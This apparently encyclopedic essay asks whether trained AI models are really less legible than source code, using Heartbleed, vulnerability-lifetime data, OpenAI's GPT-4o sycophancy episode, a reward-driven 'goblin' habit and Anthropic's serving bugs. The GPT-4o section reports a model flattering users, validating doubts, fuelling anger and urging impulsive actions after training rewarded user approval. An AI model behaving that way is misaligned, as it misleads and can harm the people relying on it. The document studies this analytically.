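# Is the gap in legibility between source code and trained AI models overstated?

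## The claimed gap and the case against it

The legibility of a computer system is the extent to which people can find, trace, repair and bound its faults by examining it. Many engineers and researchers hold that ordinary programs are quite legible and that trained AI models are barely legible. The computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and a columnist in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM quoted him in order to disagree. Sceptics of the gap more often dispute the claim about ordinary programs. They argue that people overestimate how well anyone understands ordinary software, and that the gap shrinks once that mistake is corrected.

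### How programs and trained models come about

People write a conventional program as a set of rules. "Refuse the order if the customer is under eighteen" becomes a line or two of source code, the human-readable form of a program. Another program, the compiler, translates the source code into instructions for the processor. The programmer can point to the code for the rule, and so can a stranger who opens the file years later. In careful projects, people also write down what the system must do before they write the code. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) describes how engineers of safety-critical systems start from properties that must always hold, for instance that a pilot's use of a control always moves the plane's control surfaces in a certain way. From these properties they derive requirements, such as several actuators for each surface in case one fails.

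A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is made differently. Developers choose the layout of a neural network, collect a very large amount of text and set an objective. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the trillions, and that researchers have no idea how to pick good values for them in advance. So they start with random values. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Later rounds of training, often with feedback from human raters, turn the model into one that answers questions.

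A trained model does have source code. Developers write one program to train the model and another to run it, and both are ordinary software. The program that runs the model converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a few fixed functions and repeats. An engineer could read every line of it without learning whether the model will recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, because the same program can run a different model with different weights. The relevant comparison is therefore between a program's source code and a model's weights, since those are where one would look for the cause of what each system does.

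### Four questions about a fault

"Can people understand it?" is too blunt a question to settle much. Four narrower ones serve better:

- Finding: can people notice a fault that nobody has yet reported?
- Tracing: once the system has failed, can they follow the failure to its cause?
- Repairing: can they remove that cause for good?
- Bounding: can they limit how often the system fails, or show that it never fails in a certain way?

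Suppose a payroll program underpays anyone hired on 29 February. An auditor finds the fault by spotting the faulty date logic before anyone complains. A programmer traces it by working back from a wrong payslip to the line that caused it, and repairs it by correcting the line and adding a test that runs after every later change. Bounding might take a mathematical proof or a great many trial payslips. These abilities don't always go together, since a system whose faults are easy to trace after a failure may be practically impossible to search beforehand.

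All four require a way to tell a fault from correct behaviour. A specification is a statement, written before or apart from the system, of what it must and must not do. For the payroll program, the employment contracts and the tax code would supply most of it. Where no separate specification exists, the tests can serve as one, and Kroll notes that some development methods have programmers write the tests first for that reason. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a given output is right or wrong. Some oracles are easy to apply. A program that reads memory it isn't allowed to read is almost always at fault, and a tool can detect every such access, whatever the program is for. No tool of this sort can detect whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user was too blunt, so a person has to judge that.

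### What people could read and what someone has read

Arguments about legibility often confuse whether people could read a system with whether anyone has. *Can we trust Big Data?* (Symons and Alvarado, 2016) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to knowledge about it. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Plain opacity therefore depends on who has studied the process and when, and much software is opaque in this sense. The paper's example is legacy code, old code that later programmers struggle to understand. It often still works, though nobody can say exactly how, and engineers find it easier to work around than to decipher.

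Humphreys holds that computational methods are essentially opaque. Newman, in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, disagrees, at least about scientific simulations, and attributes their opacity to modellers who neglect sound software engineering. Newman seems right about any single part of a program, since a competent person with enough time can usually work out what it does. The argument is harder to accept for a whole program with tens of millions of lines, because no one could hold all of it in mind, however tidy the code.

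Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that trained models are opaque both in practice and in principle. Models are opaque in practice because they have too many weights and connections for anyone to inspect, and developers may retrain them before a review could finish. Wood and Rebera consider them opaque in principle because training itself sets part of the program, possibly without any human knowing which elements came from people and which from statistical patterns in the data. That shows that nobody knows what the weights mean, but not that nobody could find out. Anyone who has the file can look up every weight and replay every multiplication, but they lack a method for turning those numbers into statements that a person could check. It is probably safer to describe models as opaque to present methods.

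Another argument that neural networks are opaque in principle also applies to many ordinary programs, so it does not separate the two. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* applies the idea of computational irreducibility to neural networks, which holds that even someone with perfect information about a complex system may have no way to predict its behaviour without doing all the work the system itself would do. A short program, for example, can behave in ways that nobody can foresee without running it.

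### The strong claim

Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (October 2025), written for readers outside the field, states the gap in full. Kane lists beliefs that the public has learned from decades of experience with software: mistakes in the code cause vulnerabilities; careful people can find a bug by analysing the code; a bug stays fixed once they have fixed it; the same input produces the same output; and a team that writes down its requirements can build software that meets them.

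Kane argues that each of these beliefs misleads people who apply it to AI. A model's bad behaviour comes mostly from its training data, and from large portions of it in combination, so there is no single bad document to remove. Nobody has read the data either, since reading one popular dataset at 250 words a minute would take more than 85,000 years. Developers who see a model misbehave usually retrain it with more data, and afterwards they know only that the behaviour did not appear on the prompts they tried. They can train towards narrow, testable goals such as writing English, but they cannot guarantee that a model "never tells the user to commit a crime".

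Kane says in a note to the essay that his claims about software mostly hold but break down for distributed systems (programs spread over many machines), parallel code (parts that run at the same time) and complex interactions between software and human processes. These exceptions are broad, and a bank's online service falls under all of them. His claim about lasting repairs also depends on the team writing tests to catch a bug if it returns. He concedes that a model would, technically, respond in the same way to exactly the same input. But in practice a missing question mark can change the answer, and companies deliberately add some variation.

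Kane's explanation of the claim that people can find bugs by analysing code starts with a bug that has already caused a visible problem, and smart people then reason back to its cause. In the terms above, this is tracing, and it leaves open how well people can find faults that have not yet caused trouble.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics aim mainly at finding and bounding. Their case rests on three premises:

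1. Source code hides serious faults for years, even when anyone may read it.
2. Nobody reviews a large codebase in full.
3. Developers can sample a model's outputs and so place a statistical limit on its failures, a guarantee that code lacks.

If all of this were true, the readability of code would be a largely hypothetical advantage, while the testability of models would be a real one. The usual example of a long-hidden fault is Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The writers below partly defend the other two premises, but each argues for something narrower than the whole case.

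The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *Nobody knows how large software products work* that big technology companies often cannot say which users have access to which feature until somebody investigates. He blames features that affect every other feature. A company that adds translations, for example, must translate everything it builds from then on, and one that lets large customers set their own policies must write a policy control for each new function. He also says that products change faster than anyone could document them, and that some of their behaviour results from default choices interacting, with little or no conscious intent behind it.

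Goedecke only partly supports the sceptics, however. He writes in the same essay that looking at the codebase is the only reliable way to answer many of these questions, so the answers are in the code. His companion piece, *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, disputes the computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 argument that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, which a new team cannot rebuild from documentation alone. Goedecke agrees that in big systems "nobody understands it all", but he has himself taken over abandoned code by working out one path through it from end to end and branching out from there. His evidence is personal experience, he writes more about understanding a system than about searching it for faults, and neither essay compares code with trained models.

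The premise about sampling comes from a more technical argument. Symons and Alvarado argue that conventional statistics cannot certify software because programs branch. Every if-then statement can double the number of paths through a program, so a program of 1,000 lines with one such statement in every ten lines can have up to 2<sup>100</sup> paths, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion tests a second, trying each path once would take roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe, so testers must sample. But the standard statistical techniques need some randomness in how errors are distributed, and the errors in a program may cluster for reasons that nobody can rule out without testing every path. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software intensive science*, had already concluded that nobody can characterise the error distribution of inquiry that depends on software.

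This supports the premise's claim about code, but counting paths does not show that models do better. Many neural networks contain units that pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each of these units is effectively an if-then statement, and a large network has vast numbers of them. A sceptic would have to argue instead that testers can draw inputs at random from real use and count the failures, regardless of what happens inside the model. That is a better argument, but it is not obvious why testers could not do the same with a program.

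Kroll argues that models are more legible than the claimed gap implies. He maintains that "no system is wholly inscrutable", whether learned or written, because people built it for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose, and outsiders can examine their reasons and test the outcomes. He grants that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, but he attributes this to choices by whoever controls the system, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it only partly addresses legibility, because a company can document its purposes thoroughly and still be unable to trace the cause of a particular bad answer.

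The other is John Wentworth, whose post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) compares neural networks with hand-drawn models of cause and effect. A diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" both lead to "wet sidewalk" looks easy to understand. If the labels are replaced with random strings, the mathematics stays the same but the sense of understanding disappears. Wentworth argues that the labels never guaranteed that a node tracked rain. His targets are logical and probabilistic models, but the point also applies to source code, where a variable called `total` may no longer hold the total after the code is revised. A reviewer of the post reasonably found its title too strong. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the smaller one is easier to interpret, though the comparison stops being useful when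 both have trillions.

### The reply

Defenders of the gap can grant that large programs are badly understood and still hold that models differ in kind. They give two reasons.

Learned behaviour is spread across a neural network. A kernel, the core of an operating system, may be too large for any one person to understand, but a programmer can pick out one function, read it and say what it does. Goedecke's way of reviving abandoned code depends on this, as does most software maintenance. A unit in a neural network is also easy to describe in one sense, since it adds up weighted numbers and applies a fixed function. But that description does not show what the unit contributes to an answer about tax law, and the same unit contributes to answers on many other subjects. If behaviour has no location, tracing it has no obvious end point, and a repair made by changing weights may disturb behaviour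 that nobody meant to change.

Learned behaviour is also unspecified. Developers choose data and an objective, but no document states what the model should do in each situation it will meet. Goedecke's remark about behaviour without intent shows that software products have some unspecified behaviour too, although a person wrote each of the defaults that interact to produce it. Even if interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, succeeded completely, a reader would still need a standard for judging whether any step inside the model was a fault. The same problem affects sampling, where the sceptics think models have the advantage, because someone must decide which outputs count as failures before anyone can calculate a failure rate.

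## Two case histories: Heartbleed and the flattering GPT-4o

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many large websites use for their HTTPS connections. It let strangers read the memory of other people's servers. The comparable episode for a trained model began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In both cases a written rule already discouraged or forbade the behaviour, so nobody had to invent a standard afterwards to call it a fault.

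### A request with a false length

Two computers sometimes keep a secure connection open while neither is sending anything, and each may need to check that the other is still there. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) specifies a lightweight way to do this. (RFCs are the documents in which internet engineers publish technical standards.) One side sends a short message called a heartbeat request, and the other must send the same content straight back.

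A heartbeat message starts with one byte that gives its type, followed by two bytes that give the length of its content, or payload. The payload and at least 16 bytes of random padding come next. Two bytes can hold any number up to 65,535, so a sender can claim a payload of almost 64 kilobytes regardless of the payload's actual size.

| | Honest request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed payload length | 1 byte | 65,535 bytes |
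| Actual payload | 1 byte | 1 byte |
| Actual length of the whole message (type 1, length 2, payload 1, padding 16) | 20 bytes | 20 bytes |
| Length the message would have if the claim were true | 20 bytes | 65,554 bytes |

Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016) follow the faulty code step by step in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*. The server finds the message in its memory, reads the claimed length and notes where the payload begins. It reserves enough memory for a reply of the claimed size, then copies that many bytes into the reply, starting at the payload. In the attack above, the first byte it copies is the payload and the next 16 are padding. The other 65,518 are whatever lay next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. The server sends all of it to the stranger, who can repeat the request as often as he likes.

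The code did not compare the stated payload length with the actual length of the message, which the server knows because the enclosing record has its own length. The type, length field and minimum padding take up 19 bytes, so a 20-byte message has room for a payload of only one byte. In the standard, Seggelmann and colleagues required receivers to silently discard any message whose stated payload length is too large. They also limited the whole message to 16,384 bytes, which a claimed payload of 65,535 bytes would exceed.

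### Why nobody found it for 27 months

Robin Seggelmann, the first author of the standard, also wrote the OpenSSL code, and he forgot to apply the rule that he and two co-authors had set down. According to The Register (2014), the code entered the library on New Year's Eve 2011. Seggelmann later told an interviewer that he had "missed validating a variable containing a length" and that the reviewer apparently had not noticed either. Hot Air's *Man who introduced Heartbleed security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately* (2014) quotes the interview and adds that the project's logs list Stephen Henson as the reviewer. The standard came out in February 2012, and according to Invicti's *The Heartbleed Bug*, the first release with the fault, OpenSSL 1.0.1, followed in March with heartbeats switched on by default. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw on 7 April 2014, a little over 27 months after Seggelmann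 submitted the code.

Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, thinks the mistake should have been obvious. He says it was missed because none of the thousands of large companies that used the software took the time to review it after its release. OpenSSL had one full-time worker. This is good evidence for the sceptics' premise that public code can go unread, but weaker evidence about what reviewers can find when they do read it, since hardly anybody seems to have looked.

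However, Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, notes that many tools routinely examined OpenSSL and that Heartbleed belongs to a well-known class of fault, the buffer over-read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory set aside for some data. He explains why each of the usual methods would have failed to find it.

Test suites mostly check that correct input gives correct output, and a correctly working client never misstates the length of its own message. Developers also test one implementation of a standard against another, but both are written to follow the standard, so neither would normally send a false length. Some teams use coverage tools to find lines of code that no test has executed, but even 100 per cent coverage would have meant little here because the fault was a missing length check.

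Static analysis tools, which search a program's text for faults without running it, seem to have missed Heartbleed, though they look better suited to finding it. One standard technique, taint analysis, marks all data from outside as untrusted, follows it through the program and raises an alarm if it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. In the heartbeat code, the dangerous operation is the copy, which comes only about twenty lines after the program reads the claimed length. Wheeler found that two commercial analysers, Coverity and CodeSonar, would have missed the fault, as would a third, Klocwork, in its normal configuration. He found no claim from the maker of a fourth, Fortify, that its analyser would have done better. Miller and colleagues ran static tools on the vulnerable code themselves. None found the bug, and the researchers knew of no others that had found it before the disclosure.

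The difficulty for analysis tools came from code outside those twenty lines. To recognise the claimed length as untrusted, a tool has to establish that the memory it came from was filled from the network. In OpenSSL, that happens in a distant part of the program, behind several layers of pointers (variables that hold the address of other data). An engineer at GrammaTech, the company behind CodeSonar, ran the tool on OpenSSL as soon as he heard the news. In *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar*, he attributes the difficulty to long paths through the code, many levels of indirection and calls whose destination is determined only while the program runs. Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, written from the point of view of Coverity's developers, gives much the same reason.

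GrammaTech's tool could follow data from the network, but its engineers normally left that option off because it was too slow. The tool found Heartbleed when they turned the option on for the right part of the code. Wheeler does not count this as a success, because someone who already knows where the fault is doesn't need a tool. The computer scientist John Regehr went through some of Coverity's 151 reports on OpenSSL with a class, and Heartbleed was not among them. He then simplified how the library manages memory and ran Coverity again, which produced 173 new reports, none of them about Heartbleed.

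Wheeler knows of one static tool that caught the fault in an ordinary configuration, a free program called CQual++. The evidence consists only of messages that one anonymous person at a government laboratory wrote after the disclosure. That person found the tool a bit difficult to run and interpret.

Miller and colleagues also point out that tool makers suppress uncertain results to reduce false alarms, so users can't distinguish code that a tool found clean from code that was too tangled for it to follow. They propose that tools score each region of a program for how hard it is to analyse. In their experience, the standard measures of code complexity can't replace such a score, because they did not correlate with weaknesses or with how easily tools could analyse the code. Code can therefore be readable line by line and still be too hard for the tools that engineers rely on to analyse it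 at scale. Wheeler thinks the remedy is to write simpler code.

### Two discoveries in a fortnight

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed on or around 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code, and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing company, found it independently a day or two later (Wheeler gives 2 April, while Schneier's account implies the 3rd). They used fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures.

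According to Miller and colleagues, a single malformed packet was enough to expose Heartbleed, but Wheeler lists traditional fuzzing among the methods that would have failed to find it. Traditional fuzzers usually rely on a crash to reveal a bug, and a server that copies too much memory will often keep running. A tester needs an oracle that detects the illegal read or the oversized reply. Codenomicon found the bug with a new extension to its fuzzer.

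After 27 months without a public report, two in a fortnight look like more than luck, though the published accounts don't explain the timing. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017), an account by the company that later owned Codenomicon, quotes OpenSSL's Mark Cox as saying that the coincidence increased the risk for as long as the flaw remained unpatched. Attackers do not seem to have found the flaw much earlier. Wheeler reports that researchers searched four large collections of recorded network traffic and found no Heartbleed attacks from before 7 April 2014, although they could have missed a few targeted ones.

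### Tracing, repairing and bounding Heartbleed

Of the four tasks, only finding the bug went badly throughout. Tracing it was almost trivial by comparison. Miller and colleagues needed seven short annotations on about thirty lines of code to show how a false length causes a leak. Wheeler, Regehr and the tool makers all describe the same cause, though none of them helped write OpenSSL. Outsiders can also use the project's records to find the day the bug entered the library, who wrote it and who approved it.

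The repair is public too. The reviewer who had missed the fault committed the correction, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson), which two other engineers, Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller, had prepared. It added 27 lines and removed 13 across two code files. Seggelmann had made the same omission in both, once for ordinary connections and once for a variant that tolerates lost messages. The main change is a single comparison. The server adds 1, 2, the claimed payload length and 16, and discards the message if the sum exceeds the length of the record that arrived. For the honest request in the table, the sum is 20, which equals the record's length, so the server replies. For the attack, the sum is 65,554, so the server drops the message. A comment beside the comparison cites section 4 of RFC 6520, which contains Seggelmann's own rule.

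A reader can see that this comparison handles every false length from 0 to 65,535 without testing any of them. At its best, a fix to source code can be verified this way, by reading. The fix did not undo the damage, though. Schneier explains that website operators had to install the new software, generate new encryption keys and obtain new certificates, and that their users then had to change their passwords. An attack that began with Heartbleed exposed the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients of Community Health Systems, an American hospital company.

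The correction also did not put an upper bound on the number of similar faults elsewhere in OpenSSL. Regehr describes a tool, Frama-C, that could have done so. It works out the range of values each variable can take and reports a possible fault unless it can prove there is none. In the heartbeat code, it would have calculated that the claimed length could be anything from 0 to 65,535 and that the memory holding the message was far smaller, and reported the copy as a possible fault. Regehr would not have expected to get all of OpenSSL through Frama-C "in a week or three". But a company founded by Frama-C's developers had recently used it on PolarSSL, another encryption library, and promised that the result was free of 15 numbered classes of weakness, including buffer over-reads. So in 2014 it was possible to bound the number of faults of Heartbleed's kind in at least one library of this sort,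 but doing so took work that had not been done for OpenSSL.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later with far more detail. The programmer Simon Willison, who had criticised the first post as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

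Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI used the term to cover the updated model's compliments as well as the way it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

To make an update, OpenAI takes an existing model, trains it on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Separate signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the response and so on, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each one gets. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

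A made-up example shows how such a signal can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*. Training favours the frank answer if *w* is below 0.4 and the flattering one if it is above. Nobody has written an instruction to flatter, and each signal is reasonable on its own.

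The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. The company ran fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and approved the launch.

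OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. The updated model was in general use for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, while the vulnerable versions of OpenSSL were in use for more than two years. This difference is weak evidence for sceptics of the legibility gap, because the speed had little to do with anyone's ability to examine a network. Flattery appears in ordinary conversation, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, whereas Heartbleed appeared only to someone who sent a message that no legitimate program would send. The three days also cover only the sudden worsening. OpenAI wrote that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", so it had already been somewhat sycophantic, though it is unclear for how long.

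The user trial deserves more attention than the speed, because the sceptics' third premise relies on this kind of evidence. OpenAI sampled real use and measured people's reactions, which were favourable. People often approve of flattery, so a trial that counts approval will score a flattering model as an improvement instead of detecting the fault. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI surer of the wrong conclusion.

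OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The heartbeat standard also contained the relevant rule, and OpenSSL's developers had no test for it. That test would have been much easier to write than one for sycophancy, because a programmer can turn Seggelmann's rule into a comparison of two numbers. To test for sycophancy, someone has to decide when encouragement becomes flattery, and reasonable judges will disagree about some replies.

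### How firmly OpenAI could name the cause

In its longer account, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It says each of the changes in the update "may have played a part" when combined with the others. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI wrote this account within a week of withdrawing the update, and it offers only plausible contributors and a plausible mechanism. With Heartbleed, anyone can point to the place in the code where the missing comparison should have been.

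OpenAI could learn more by retraining the model with each change left out in turn and measuring how much it flattered. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight training runs, including one with no changes, and each further change would double the number. The experiment would also need a reliable measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI had not yet built into its launch process. Neither account reports such an experiment. Even a clear result would show which training changes caused the flattery, but not what they changed inside the network.

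OpenAI didn't need to know the cause to repair the model. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick and effective, and software companies do the same when a release goes wrong, but it discards the good changes along with the bad. OpenSSL's users could add one comparison and keep everything else in version 1.0.1, whereas OpenAI had no equivalent way to remove only the tendency to flatter and keep the fresher data and better use of memory.

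The company promised that for later releases it would add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, give more weight to its expert testers and let some volunteers try models early. These measures make it more likely that somebody will notice a similar fault, but they don't prevent training from producing one.

Neither account gives a figure for how often the withdrawn version or the restored one flattered users. OpenAI calls the restored version "more balanced", but that only compares the two, so the public record gives no upper limit on how often either one flatters users.

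### A habit that OpenAI traced to one reward

OpenAI handled a sillier problem much better a year later. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. Staff looked into its verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and staff began a second investigation.

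They noticed that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructs the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response from other settings.

That pointed to the training for this personality. OpenAI's staff took responses the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others that answered the same task without them. Only the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked.

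The models also mentioned goblins to people who had never selected Nerdy, so OpenAI measured how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that a habit rewarded in one setting had spread to the rest. Later training probably reinforced the habit, because OpenAI reuses some of a model's own responses as training examples. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

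OpenAI traced this habit to a cause. It compared like with like, found a specific signal and checked a prediction about how the habit would spread. Its success weakens any claim that nobody can ever trace a learned behaviour to its cause. But OpenAI was somewhat lucky, because a computer can count the word "goblin" in millions of responses without judging whether each one is good, and flattery can't be counted that way. OpenAI also found the cause in the training process, without needing to look at the weights. This is like an engineer discovering that a faulty machine on the production line is damaging parts, which is useful to know but does not explain what is wrong inside a given part.

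The repair was only partly successful. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that tells the model to avoid mentioning goblins, and its account includes a command that lets users remove the instruction. The habit was still in the weights, and the instruction only discouraged the model from showing it, whereas a programmer who corrects a line of source code removes the old line.

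### Ordinary bugs that looked like a worse model

When users complain that a model has got worse, its weights may not be the cause. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to report poor answers, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes to three faults in the software and configuration that ran the models.

One fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Another fault occasionally made the software choose words that didn't belong in the answer, so a few people who asked questions in English received some Thai in the middle of the reply.

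Engineers had particular trouble with the remaining bug. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and other software then picks one of the likely words. To do this faster, Anthropic used an approximate method for finding the most probable words, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024, and the workaround happened to hide the compiler bug as well. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The compiler bug then appeared inconsistently, depending on which operations ran before and after it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

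This does not fit the view that people can simply read source code. Anthropic took about a month to correct the routing fault. Its usual tests missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at many of the conversations in which things had gone wrong. As at OpenAI, tests and a limited first release failed to catch the problem, and user complaints helped to reveal it.

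Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, could reproduce the compiler bug in a short piece of code, which they shared with the engineers who had developed the approximate method. The symptom from December 2024 had a separate cause, a mismatch in the precision at which two parts of the system were calculating. They corrected the routing and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, without retraining a model. They could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled the change back there too as a precaution. In that instance they were in roughly the same position as OpenAI in April, with a fix but no confirmed cause.

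### How the choice of cases tilts the comparison

Heartbleed became famous because it was severe and had been there for years. Bugs that a reviewer catches in an afternoon don't get case histories, so Heartbleed is weak evidence of what usually happens to faults in code. GPT-4o's sycophancy became famous because millions of people could see it at once. A model that gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations, or only in a language that few of its testers speak, would probably cause no outcry and lead to no public account. Comparing Heartbleed's 27 months with GPT-4o's three days therefore compares a security hole that was hard to notice with a change of personality that was obvious to users.

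Other cases would have given a different impression. Miller and colleagues also examined a serious flaw in the internet address lookup code of glibc, a basic library on Linux systems. The static tools they ran failed to find it, and they also knew of no success with tools that run the program. If that flaw were the example for source code and the goblins were the example for trained models, tracing problems would look respectable for both, and finding them would look worse for code than it does here.

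Anyone could download OpenSSL and check the explanation of Heartbleed, and several rival companies did. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's account of GPT-4o largely on trust, because only OpenAI has the reward signals, training data and weights. The account may be vague about the cause partly because of that secrecy, or because OpenAI published it within days, and the company may have learned more later.

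Heartbleed shows that serious faults in public code don't always come to light soon, and the goblins show that learned behaviour can have a traceable cause. But most of the sceptics' argument is about how often such things happen, which neither case can establish. We would need data from many projects to know whether Heartbleed's 27 months was long or ordinary for a vulnerability.

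## How long faults survive in code, and how much of it is reviewed

Heartbleed lasted 27 months, which is short for a vulnerability in OpenSSL. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated that OpenSSL vulnerabilities last 2,602 days on average, a little over seven years, from the change that introduces them to the change that fixes them. The average across eleven large open-source projects was 1,501 days, or about four years. The sceptics are therefore right that serious faults stay hidden in source code for years, though the averages depend a good deal on how researchers date a fault and which faults they can count.

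### How researchers date a fault

Open-source projects record each change to their code as a commit, with its date, its author and the lines it altered. Researchers can often find the commit that fixed a vulnerability, because its message or a public database entry links the two. The commit that introduced the vulnerability is much harder to find, since its author didn't know there was anything to report.

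Alexopoulos and colleagues chose projects written mainly in C and C++, each with at least 100 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, and linked 5,914 vulnerabilities to their fixes. Project maintainers and other researchers had already traced the origins of 1,171 of these by hand. For the rest, the team used a standard tool to find the commits that last changed the lines each fix removed and the lines on either side of any code it added. They then estimated the vulnerability's origin date by averaging the dates of those commits, giving more weight to commits that accounted for more lines. For example, if a commit from 1 January 2012 last changed seven of ten such lines and a commit from 1 January 2016 last changed the other three, the estimate would be March 2013, although the code may not have changed that month.

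A date like that is of little use for a single vulnerability. When the researchers tested the method on the 1,171 hand-traced cases, its errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, though they mostly cancelled out, leaving an average overestimate of 117 days. The team therefore reports averages only for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities. They put the margin of error at about 395 days either way for a group of 20, and 176 days for a group of 100.

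| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump (records network traffic) | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| PHP (programming language) | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| Apache httpd (web server) | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| Wireshark (analyses network traffic) | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| QEMU (emulates computers) | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
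| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| FFmpeg (processes video) | 1,092 | 846 |
| Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser) | 758 | 585 |
| All vulnerabilities | 1,501 | 1,078 |

Lifetimes in the whole sample roughly follow an exponential curve. If the fit were exact, about 22 per cent of the surviving vulnerabilities would disappear each year, and one that had lasted ten years would be no closer to discovery than one introduced last month. One would expect this pattern if people found faults more or less at random, but not if they worked through the code from end to end.

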